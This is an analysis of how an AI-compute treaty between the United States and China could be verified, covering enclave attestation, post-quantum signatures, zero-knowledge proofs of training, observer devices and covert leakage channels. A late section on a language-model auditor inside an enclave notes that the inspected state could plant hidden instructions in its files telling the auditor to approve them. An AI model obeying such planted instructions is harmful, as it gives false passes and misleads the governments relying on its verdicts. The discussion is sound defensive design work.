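SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and the H100 all sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys. A manufacturer could add a new signature method through a firmware update, but the chip checks its firmware against a public key that the factory fixed in hardware. If that key uses RSA or elliptic curves, a state with a quantum computer could sign its own firmware and read any new keys the chip held. Protection against quantum attacks therefore has to start in the hardware, as it does in some open designs. Version 2 of Caliptra has circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, and OpenTitan can check its firmware with SLH-DSA. An observer device designed for the treaty could use hash-based signatures from the start.

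The larger sizes would not trouble a treaty. The proof sizes below come from Sheybani and colleagues.

| | Elliptic curves | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a key, both messages | 64 bytes | 2,272 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes (ML-DSA-65) or 7,856 bytes (smallest SLH-DSA) |
| One proof | 120–500 bytes (pairing-based) | 10 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (hash-based) |

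If an enclave report and its certificates contain five signatures and four public keys, switching to ML-DSA would increase the 2,355-byte Intel report to about 26 kilobytes. Reports from 10,000 accelerators would then fill about 260 megabytes. A laptop can check an ML-DSA signature in under a millisecond. A 200-kilobyte proof every week for thirty years would fill 312 megabytes, and the inspected state would save some computation by leaving off the proof's pairing-based outer layer.

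### Algorithms that the states can replace

Engineers call a system crypto-agile if its owners can change the cryptography without rebuilding everything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* explains the usual method, in which a program calls a general encryption function and a separate layer looks up which algorithm and key length to use. A treaty could likewise require "an approved signature" and name the approved algorithms in an annex that technical staff can amend. Each algorithm should have an expiry date, so that a state hoping to exploit a weak one cannot keep it in use by delaying an amendment.

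The states could also combine algorithms. They could set up each key with a Chinese algorithm, an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, then hash the three results together. An eavesdropper would have to break all three. Signatures can work the same way if a report counts only when every signature on it is valid.

Governments could avoid public-key methods for messages between capitals by exchanging keys in person. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 used one-time tapes, random keys as long as the messages, which each country delivered through its embassy. This encryption is secure against any computer. A memory card could hold enough key for thirty years of weekly proofs. Quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals, is another option. According to Żarski and colleagues, several national security agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses, partly because practical networks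 need relay stations that both ends trust.

### Renewing the archive

An old attestation carries no reliable date once its signature method has failed. The random number in it shows that the chip signed the report after the verifying state chose that number. Nothing shows that the inspected state did not forge it ten years later. The same is true of old pairing-based proofs. The states can solve this by putting a date on the evidence while the old method still works, and renewing the archive every five years:

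1. The inspected state computes a new Merkle root of its old records with the currently approved hash function.
2. The verifying state picks random blocks, and the inspected state shows, inside a proof or a jointly guarded enclave, that each block belongs to both the old root and the new one.
3. Both states sign and date a list containing the two roots, all the reports and proofs received so far, and the previous signed list.
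4. They publish a hash of the list somewhere that neither can alter, such as a newspaper. The company Surety began doing this for its customers in the *New York Times* in 1995.

If the old hash function later fails, a doctored record might match the old root but not the new one. Random checks would probably miss a single altered block, so the state should prove that short, important records, such as its declared totals, are the same under both roots. It should do the same for elliptic-curve commitments. In the earlier example, it would publish a hash of the pair 7 and 4, with a proof that this pair opens the old commitment, so that it could not later switch to 4 and 5.

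If only the signature method is weakening, the states can skip the first two steps and sign the list again with a new method. If the hash function is weakening, the inspected state has to hash every record again. Hashing 81 terabytes of saved weights at 10 gigabytes per second would take a little over two hours.

Renewing the cryptography cannot protect a secret that has already left the country, so the surest protection is to keep the evidence at home. In the protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, only roots and proofs leave the developer's site. A 32-byte hash is too short to contain a model's weights, so no computer a rival builds by 2057 could recover them from it. The rival could still use the hash to confirm a guess about something short, such as the total number of operations, unless the random number in each commitment is long.

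## Which method would each side of a rivalry accept?

In a reciprocal treaty, each government has its own computing checked by the same method it relies on to check its rival's. The table shows what each side could lose if a method failed, and whether that side would find out.

| Method | What the inspected state could lose | Would it notice? | How the verifying state could get a false pass | Would it notice? |
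|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the verifying state's chips | logs or weights, through a hidden channel | only if it records everything that leaves the room | the inspected state steals a chip's key | unlikely, because a forged report looks genuine |
| Enclave on the inspected state's chips | little | – | the manufacturer certifies a false key for its own government | unlikely, for the same reason |
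| Zero-knowledge proof | part of the log, hidden in the proof's random numbers | only if it computes the proof on two different machines | invented records or a missing equation | not from the proof |
| Joint computation | its totals, if the protocol assumes that nobody cheats | unlikely, unless the protocol includes tags | the inspected state enters a false total | only by inspecting sites |
| Each side's own devices | data that the rival's device smuggles out | probably, because it gets a copy of every signal | a cable that bypasses the device | probably, if guards inspect the cables |

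The last row refers to the design by Cankaya in which the two states check each other's equipment.

Leaks are harder to repair than false passes. A verifying state that discovers a false pass can demand a new check or leave the treaty, although its rival may have gained months by then. An inspected state whose weights have leaked cannot get them back. The state with the stronger models therefore has more reason to insist on secrecy, and the state that is behind has more reason to insist on detection. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a state with a large lead may not want monitoring at all if it expects the lead to last.

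Since neither state can count on noticing a failure, each is likely to judge a method largely by who built it.

### Where the chips come from

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the accelerators that train leading models. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, most of which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC now produces.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful model. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that these chips had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. A Chinese security official would have reason to ask what happened to them on the way. Nvidia has since stopped these sales, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves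 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

To use an enclave check, the two states would have to agree on whose chip signs the verdict. The next table shows only the risks from the chip's manufacturer, but the inspected state might also steal a key from a machine it holds.

| Who made the chip that signs | When the United States checks China | When China checks the United States |
|---|---|---|
| An American company | China risks a leak | China risks a forged verdict |
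| A Chinese company | the United States risks a forged verdict | the United States risks a leak |
| A company from the verifying state | China risks a leak | the United States risks a leak |
| A company from the inspected state | the United States risks a forged verdict | China risks a forged verdict |

China would be unlikely to accept American chips for both checks, even from several makers. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

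The arrangement in the third row treats both states equally and protects the verdict from tampering by the chip manufacturer. Each government would bring its own chips to its rival's data centre, and the inspected state would control what left the room to try to prevent a leak. But the United States would have to let Chinese processors read American training logs, and would also have to send advanced accelerators to China to re-run samples. Congress is meanwhile considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

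China could build on chips from Hygon, a Chinese company that licensed AMD's processor designs in 2016. Hygon sells server chips that support confidential virtual machines similar to AMD's and may share some of AMD's weaknesses.

### China's questions for Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, according to a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It asked Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors and supply documents, but did not identify a particular back door.

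The regulator may also have had a commercial motive. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and Washington had just allowed H20 sales to resume after a ban in April. Thubron reported in *China summons Nvidia over potential security concerns in H20 chips* that Nvidia was believed to have ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC that week.

Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a hidden control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but Beijing cannot confirm it while Nvidia encrypts its firmware and keeps much of the design secret.

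Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had advised companies against using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Parts of the Chinese military have nonetheless wanted Nvidia's products. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes about 500 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which military units tried to obtain them. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations on a US trade blacklist, though the records don't show that every deal included Nvidia chips.

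These purchases are weak evidence of whether China would trust an Nvidia enclave. A military laboratory that wants a fast chip can run it on a closed network and ignore its signature, but a treaty check depends on that signature and requires sending the report outside the building.

### American plans to track exported chips

The proposal the Chinese regulator mentioned is the Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to show whether exported AI chips have gone to prohibited destinations. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and signals that reveal a chip's location (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that owners could move chips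 before a scheduled audit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed.

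On 30 November Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, under which neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the system uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration unaltered. Nvidia will use the system to verify the identity and location of chips for inspections by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The system covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

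Customers know they have installed Fleet Intelligence, anyone can read the program that collects the data, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it can shut down a chip. But the company that would certify an American enclave for a treaty check now also gathers evidence for the US government, so Beijing could hardly regard the company's signature as neutral.

### American distrust of Chinese hardware

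American officials are just as suspicious of Chinese equipment. A 2012 report by the House Intelligence Committee recommended keeping Huawei and ZTE out of sensitive US networks, although the public version did not identify a specific back door. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment, and in 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist. From December 2027 another law will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain SMIC's chips, so they would need an exemption to buy most Ascend accelerators for a treaty check.

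China took similar action in May 2023, when its Cyberspace Administration barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory maker Micron, saying its products had failed a security review. The agency did not publish the technical details.

Both governments worry about what a rival could force its companies to do in future. An audit that found nothing wrong would only partly reassure them, because an honest manufacturer could still receive a secret order later.

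### Software that both sides can read

A zero-knowledge proof avoids most of the dispute over whose hardware to trust, because its validity does not depend on the chip that computed it. China could produce a proof on Huawei accelerators, and the United States could check it on an Intel laptop. The same would work in reverse, so neither state would have to buy or admit its rival's hardware for the proof itself. Each could read the equations and write its own checker from the published description.

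Even if both states have equal access to a proof system, the one with the better cryptographers might find a flaw first and keep quiet about it. The United States and China both have strong research communities, so this matters less between them than between either of them and a smaller country.

The question of who made the hardware returns with the observer device, although each state can build its own.

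### Three bets on what will be ready first

Gloria Z argues for commercial enclaves whose manufacturers open their designs, and eventually their factories, to audit. Her case depends on commercial demand for private AI services, but most customers don't ask for that much openness. She concedes that letting an auditor into the factory only moves the trust from the manufacturer to the auditor, so two rivals would probably each want their own auditors there.

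Cankaya rejects a shared trusted chip and would have each state trust only chips it has fabricated and assembled at home. Under this rule, even the United States could not trust Nvidia accelerators made in Taiwan. The proposed design therefore uses small domestic processors to supervise the fast, untrusted chips that re-run the work. Cankaya wants a system the states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%.

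This approach depends on guards, inspection of the shared parts, and agreement between two sets of machines. If the machines disagree, the system releases no verdict, and the states have to decide whether the cause was a fault or cheating. A malicious device could also leak one bit of information to its owner by failing on purpose, so the states would need to agree in advance how many faults they would tolerate. The design is still a working draft, and nobody has tested the whole system.

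Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect proofs of training to be ready years before specially designed verification chips. That timeline depends on whether engineering can solve the remaining problems, above all proving backpropagation. Cankaya would switch to proofs if they matured, but does not want to wait for them.

Commercial enclaves are the closest of these routes to being ready for use, but they suit China least. China's objection would weaken if Chinese manufacturers offered enclaves of similar quality and both states required signatures from both countries' chips. Cankaya's route and the proof route treat the two states more equally, but each needs equipment or mathematics that nobody has shown to work at full scale.

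### Whose word the leaders take

Few leaders could judge the security of an enclave or a proof themselves, so they would ask their own experts. In 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a network of about 170 land stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. A few months later the United States presented data from new underground tests, which suggested the network would identify fewer explosions than the scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the question. A newly discovered flaw in a proof system could cause a similar dispute, especially if only one side's experts had found it.

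A proof may also be less persuasive than an inspection, even if it provides better evidence. Inspectors can describe a guarded room and show photographs of the seals, whereas a proof is a file that experts say is valid. In the United States, a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so the experts would have to convince many people besides the president. They could show witnesses that the checker rejects a false log, but this would show only that it catches that particular falsehood.

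An advantage of proofs that leaders may find easier to understand is that the inspected state can examine the whole file before sending it. War on the Rocks argues that the inspected state should be able to verify what a check collected, kept and disclosed. The state can search human inspectors' bags, but it cannot check what they remember.

Experts also cannot say how much doubt is acceptable. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union feared inspectors would spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground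 tests.

An AI treaty would involve the same kind of choice. Mathematicians can calculate how likely a sampled audit is to catch a falsified log, but governments have to decide what chance is enough. When the Senate considered a missile treaty in 1988, the veteran American negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A working monthly check would reveal a breach of the computing limit within about a month. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the rival could do with the finished model in the meantime.

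More checking does not always make agreement easier. War on the Rocks warns that a series of simple verdicts could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and power data. Domestic opponents of the treaty could also use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which the rival might refuse.

War on the Rocks therefore considers a weaker agreement that would require states to declare large training runs and accept monitoring of them, but would not cap them. A state that missed a violation would go without a warning, but it would not have given up an advantage by limiting its own work. Such an agreement would go further than the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September.

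The article suggests that a jointly governed secretariat receive the reports. Trump might find that hard to accept. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might more readily accept a bilateral arrangement in which American experts did the checking.

### States without their own chips or cryptographers

Most countries make no accelerators and have few cryptographers, but some of them host large data centres. The new US rules on remote access cover several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A data centre in Malaysia might contain American chips that a Chinese company rents. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can help show where those chips are, but TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

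It is then unclear which state is being inspected. Malaysia controls the building, the Chinese company owns the secrets, and the chip's manufacturer is subject to American law. Washington and Beijing would need Malaysia's consent to place guards or observer devices there under a treaty, and Malaysia could refuse or ask for something in return.

Other countries would also want to know whether the two powers were keeping their promises. Enclaves would require them to trust at least one rival's manufacturers, while proofs would let them run both an American checker and a Chinese one and see whether both accepted the proof. This protects them if one rival is dishonest, but not if both secretly agree to exceed the limit, because neither would then have a reason to expose the other.

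These countries could pool their expertise. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives all its member states data from its monitoring stations and trains their analysts, but leaves each government to judge whether an event was a test. A similar body could keep an archive of Merkle roots and proofs, maintain its own checker and train officials to use it.

Third states would therefore want proofs that anyone can check later. The two rivals might prefer a live exchange, which proves nothing to outsiders, so third states would have to press for publicly checkable proofs during the negotiations.

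They could also take part in the ceremony that creates a proof system's parameters, since one honest participant is enough to keep the secret safe. A government without cryptographers could still send officials to roll dice for its secret number, but it would have to trust whoever wrote the software that used the number.

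## How can hardware and proofs be combined?

The states in a treaty could require both an enclave report and a zero-knowledge proof, or use one method to make up for the other's weakness. Whether this makes a check safer depends on how the methods are combined, and the same combination can make it safer for one side but not the other.

### What a second check does to the odds

Suppose an enclave check has a 10% chance of giving a false pass and a 10% chance of leaking, and a proof has a 5% chance of each. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody can measure the real chances. If the treaty requires both checks to pass, a cheater has to defeat both. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. But both checks read the secret log, so either can leak it. On the same assumption, the chance of a leak is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%.

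| Arrangement | False pass | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave alone | 10% | 10% |
| Proof alone | 5% | 5% |
| Both must pass | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Either is enough | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Requiring both trusted hardware and a cryptographic proof helps the verifying state but disadvantages the inspected state. If either one breaks down, even an honest inspected state is left without a verdict.

The 0.5% figure holds only if the enclave and the proof fail independently. Suppose the enclave and a zkVM both run the same counting program, and there is a 2% chance that a mistake in it lets a false log pass. That 2% is included in both the enclave's 10% and the proof's 5%. Both checks then fail 2% of the time because of the shared program and about 0.2% of the time by coincidence, so the chance of a false pass is about 2.2%, more than four times the earlier figure. If the shared mistake accounted for the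 proof's whole 5%, the enclave would fail whenever the proof did and would add no protection.

Two teams could write separate programs for the enclave and the proof, but both checks could still fail for the same reasons. Either check would accept an invented log, and a quantum computer could break the elliptic curves behind the enclave's signature and a pairing-based proof.

### Enclaves for the whole run, proofs for a sample

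Enclaves are cheap enough to cover a whole training run, while proofs are not, so the states could use proofs only to spot-check what the enclaves sign:

1. The accelerators train in confidential mode. For each block of work, they sign a record of the operations and a hash of the results.
2. The inspected state publishes the Merkle root of these records.
3. The verifying state picks blocks at random.
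4. The inspected state proves that the arithmetic in each chosen block was correct.

In the example run, the log has 300,000 blocks and the verifying state picks 300 of them. If a state can forge the chips' signatures and falsifies 1% of the blocks, the sample misses all the false blocks about 5% of the time. If the chance of such a forgery is 10%, the chance of a false pass is again about 0.5%.

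Proving the 300 sampled blocks would still take about as much computing as the whole run, because the sample is a thousandth of the run and VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the work they check. Cutting the log into 30 million smaller blocks would reduce this to about 1%, because the number of blocks to check would stay at 300. The enclaves would slow training by about another 13%, judging by measurements on eight accelerators.

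If a manufacturer certified a false key for its own government, the key alone would no longer be enough to produce a false pass. This would reduce one of China's main objections to American chips. The enclaves also add little risk of a leak, because the accelerators already handle the weights during training and only signed records leave the site.

But the proofs back up the enclaves only for work recorded in the log. A state with stolen keys could leave 9,000 of its 10,000 accelerators out of the log, and every sampled block would still be genuine. The design also can't be used until there is a working proof of pre-training.

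### A proof about an attestation

An enclave's report identifies the chip that signed it. The verifying state could track one machine across checks and, if its own companies made the chip, look up the buyer. The report also gives the firmware version, which suggests what known attacks would work.

The inspected state can avoid this by keeping the report and sending a zero-knowledge proof about it. The report is the private input, and the proof shows that:

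- a machine on the agreed register signed the report
- the report contains the measurement of the agreed program and an approved firmware version
- it also contains the published Merkle root, the verifying state's latest random number and the words "within the limit"

The register can be a Merkle tree. With 500 machines, nine hashes show that a key belongs to the tree, and the proof hides which key it is.

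In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, which hides a security chip's identity by letting it sign as an unnamed member of a group. Intel used a related scheme in early versions of SGX. Blockchain developers now check Intel reports inside zkVMs, though mainly to save computation rather than to hide the chip's identity. An early open-source circuit for a signature similar to those in the reports had about 1.5 million equations. At a million equations per second, proving a report with five signatures would take only about eight seconds.

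Hiding which chip signed a report makes a stolen key more dangerous, because one key could sign every report unnoticed. The states can prevent this with tags. When a machine joins the register, the inspected state commits to a secret number for it. Each later proof includes a tag, the hash of that secret number and the current check's number. Two reports from the same machine in one check would have the same tag, but its tags from different checks would look unrelated. If all 10,000 accelerators had to report, 10,000 different tags would show that 10,000 registered keys had signed.

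In the earlier example, this arrangement raises the chance of a false pass to 14.5%, because a cheater can succeed by breaking the enclave or by exploiting a flaw in the proof. The chance of leaking the log stays at 10% because only the enclave reads it, and a leak from the proof would expose at most the report. A proof about an attestation therefore protects the inspected state, but the verifying state must still trust the chip as much as before.

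### Record all the traffic, re-run a sample

Cankaya relies on neither an enclave nor, for now, a proof. Observer devices commit to everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, and computers in a guarded room later re-run a random sample of the work:

1. The observer devices hash the network traffic in small groups of packets and sign the hashes. Their circuits are fixed and ignore the meaning of the data, so an attacker has no software to take over.
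2. Both states receive the hashes. The inspected state keeps the data itself, along with a manifest that matches hashes to files and answers.
3. The verifying state chooses some hashes and sends its choice into the room through a one-way optical link. The room is inside the inspected state's data centre.
4. The inspected state supplies the matching data and the details needed to repeat the work.
5. At least three computers receive identical inputs. The inspected state trusts one, the verifying state another and a third party the last. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and tests whether the treaty allowed it.
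6. Optical splitters copy every computer's output, so that all parties can compare them. The room releases a verdict only if the computers agree.
7. The inspected state resends the verdict as new light, as it does with the observer devices' hashes.

The inspected state fails the check if the data are missing or don't match their hash. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the state may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the states investigate.

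Each state relies on its own computer. The inspected state cannot produce a false pass unless it deceives the verifying state's machine, and the inspected state can see everything that machine sends out. The sceptics' calculation still applies to leaks, because three computers now read the secrets. Cankaya proposes controlling what leaves the room rather than controlling the computers. The room could be as small as three server racks, so the states could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

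The states can also recheck old hashes with better software, which makes cheating riskier because the inspected state cannot know what future tests will check for.

### A fast machine that nobody has to trust

A computer simple enough for a government to trust is too slow to re-run a large model. Cankaya therefore splits the job between a small trusted computer, the instructor, and a fast commercial accelerator that it controls, the executor. The instructor sends the executor the inputs of a calculation but not the result that the inspected state claimed, and then compares the two results itself.

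The matrix product from the section on proofs shows why this matters. Suppose the inspected state claims that one entry is 37 when the true value is 36. If the executor knew the claim, a hidden function in it could return 37 without multiplying anything. Since the executor has only the two matrices, it has to do the arithmetic to get an answer that might match, and an honest calculation gives 36.

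However, the inspected state supplies those inputs. If it had also tampered with the executor, it could hide the false answer in a harmless-looking part of the data. The verifying state could reduce this risk by choosing executors at random from ordinary stock and repeating some of the work on a different make of chip.

### How a fault leaks one bit

The verifying state's computer reads the inspected state's secrets but can send out only the agreed verdict. It can still leak information by causing a disagreement. The verifying state could program it to give a wrong result whenever a particular digit in the secret data is 1. The computers would then disagree, no verdict would appear, and the verifying state would learn that the digit was 1. A normal verdict would mean it was 0.

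Any agreed limit on faults therefore has to be strict. If the states accepted three faults in 1,000 checks, the verifying state could also send information through its choice of which checks failed. There are about 167 million ways to pick up to three checks out of 1,000, enough to encode about 27 bits. That is far less than a model's weights, but it could convey the number of operations in a secret run to eight digits. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The room could release one combined verdict for every hundred checks, so that faults would reveal at most one bit per hundred. Releasing the verdicts at fixed times would stop the verifying state's computer from using delays as a signal.

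### Getting different computers to agree

Comparing outputs works only if honest computers produce identical results, but rounding, which also complicates proofs of training, can make their results differ. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that results from the same small text-processing model, run with the same software, differed by up to 1.9 × 10<sup>-7</sup> between two common types of processor.

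Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. On Nvidia accelerators, unmodified software gave identical results every time when five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests that the chip processed together

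Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the inspected state would have to record one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces an accelerator's rounding on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of four types of Nvidia chip on blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model. In one attention block, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers. Each party in the guarded room could therefore use its own processors and still get the same answer.

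The method is slow, but the sample can be small. If a state misreported 0.1% of a cluster's answers, checking 3,200 randomly chosen answers a day would detect this with a probability of about 96%, however many answers the cluster produced. Cankaya estimates that the checks would take between three and a few hundred processors, depending on the length of the texts and the size of the sample. The estimate rises at least tenfold when it includes the extra work of imitating the chip.

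The program does not cover training, mixture-of-experts models or chips from other manufacturers. Training is the most serious gap for a computing limit, because its backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes different accelerators produce identical results, in both training and inference, by fixing the order of every addition. This made a model with about a billion parameters around 60% slower, which would be acceptable for a small sample. If two computers reach different results, *Verde* has them compare hashes of intermediate results until they find the first operation on which they differ. A referee with little computing power then repeats only that operation.

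In a run of 100,000 steps, the computers could compare 100 hashes spaced 1,000 steps apart, then 100 more within the disputed stretch, and then the remaining ten steps one by one. Arun and colleagues calculate that with 100 hashes per round, each computer would repeat less than 1.1% of the training. The referee sees part of the model or data, so it would have to stay inside the guarded room. It would help the states there distinguish a faulty machine from deliberate cheating, and could show which side's computer had deliberately failed.

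### Designs for the observer device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed specification for the device that records the traffic, which it calls a Secure Gateway Device. The device would sit behind the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It would hash the contents and rewrite parts of each network packet that could carry hidden messages, such as arbitrary port and sequence numbers. The two states would choose the replacement numbers jointly, the same way they choose log blocks for an audit, so neither could hide messages in the numbers.

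Nobody has built the device, but the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The inspected state would need a lot of storage, because services that send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A data centre that produced a billion tokens a day would have to store about 200 gigabytes a day.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure how much undeclared work could still get out undetected. If a permitted model predicts each outgoing token with 99% confidence, each token can carry only about 0.015 bits of hidden information, and a million tokens can carry less than two kilobytes. The sampled re-runs could take place in an enclosure controlled by either the verifying state or the inspected state, or inside a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal includes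 a plan for a prototype but no results. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea against an attacker who hides a model's weights in ordinary answers. Their method allows for the small variations that honest hardware produces, and they tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

For a service that answers users, a few hundred accelerators can share one monitored connection. Monitoring training requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or devices on the internal links, which are much faster and harder to monitor. Devices at a boundary around all 10,000 accelerators in the example would capture the data going in and the model coming out, but not the internal exchanges that show each training step. Computers in the room would therefore have to re-run steps from weights that the inspected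 state saved and committed to during the run.

Several parts of the system exist in some form, mostly in settings where nobody expected a hostile state:

| Part | What people have built | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | commercial network taps, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange | a device with fixed circuits that rival states could use |
| Removing hidden messages from packets | a reprogrammed network switch | the same function in fixed circuits |
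| Comparing outputs before release | a prototype with 30 identical processors on one chip, and a small checking circuit with 3,543 lines of code | computers from different makers, run by parties that distrust each other |
| Repeating AI work exactly | the program for a 4-billion-parameter model | training and other kinds of model |
| The guarded room | information barriers for warhead inspections, which work on the same principle | a room that can run large models |

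How to install each party's machines and supply them with power is also unsolved, since a power line can carry signals out of a building. In the discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader pointed out that the design does not rule out secret data centres. Cankaya agreed but called this a separate and mostly political problem.

### Replacing the room with proofs

If proofs needed little enough computation, Cankaya would use them instead of the guarded room. The observer devices would still record the traffic, but the inspected state would prove that the chosen samples came from permitted work. The verifying state's computers would then never read the inspected state's secrets, and those secrets could no longer leak through deliberate faults.

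Cankaya's estimate for inference is encouraging. At zkLLM's published speed, one accelerator makes about 108 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. A hundred accelerators, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, would make about 11,000. If every proof passed, the verifying state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. zkLLM's tests suggest that proving time grows only with the square root of the model's size. If so, a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many accelerators to make the same number of proofs.

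These proofs apply to a rounded copy of the model, so their results would not match the recorded traffic exactly. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce the accelerator's own rounding inside a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a floating-point circuit for training, which addresses part of this problem.

### A language model as the inspector

The designs so far work best for rules that a program can test, but some treaty questions need judgement, such as whether a laboratory's code trains a model for a forbidden military use. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting a large language model inside an enclave as the auditor. The model reads the inspected side's private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The verifying side never sees the model's reasons.

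Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. One session can't reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could. A treaty would have to limit the total number of bits revealed over its lifetime. Forty questions a week could reveal up to 4,160 bits a year, or 520 bytes.

Rowstron, who works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested the idea on the published code for 21 computer science papers. For each paper, the auditor answered whether the code matched the paper and whether it supported the paper's results. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. When the auditor had the right code, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and the other five appeared justified on inspection. When Rowstron swapped in an unrelated paper, all 42 answers were "no".

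The audits gave less reliable answers about whether the code was complete, whether it was good enough for real use and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed. That rate would be hard to defend in a dispute between governments.

In the test, Rowstron simulated the enclave and its attestation, and ran the language model on an outside company's servers, so that company could read the code. A treaty version would have to run the model inside the enclave.

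The inspected state could also hide instructions in its files that tell the auditor to approve them. The audit keeps a signed record of every file the auditor read, so evidence of the hidden instructions would survive. But the auditor encrypts the full record so only the inspected side can open it. A company might have to produce the record in court, but a government could refuse unless the treaty treated refusal as a failed check.

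### The designs side by side

| Design | What the verifying state must trust | Cost | Readiness | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves for all work, proofs for a sample | the chips' keys or the proofs, and other evidence that no work is missing | about 13% slower training, plus 1% to 100% of the run's computing for proofs | enclaves on sale, proofs of pre-training not yet possible | that the recorded training happened as declared |
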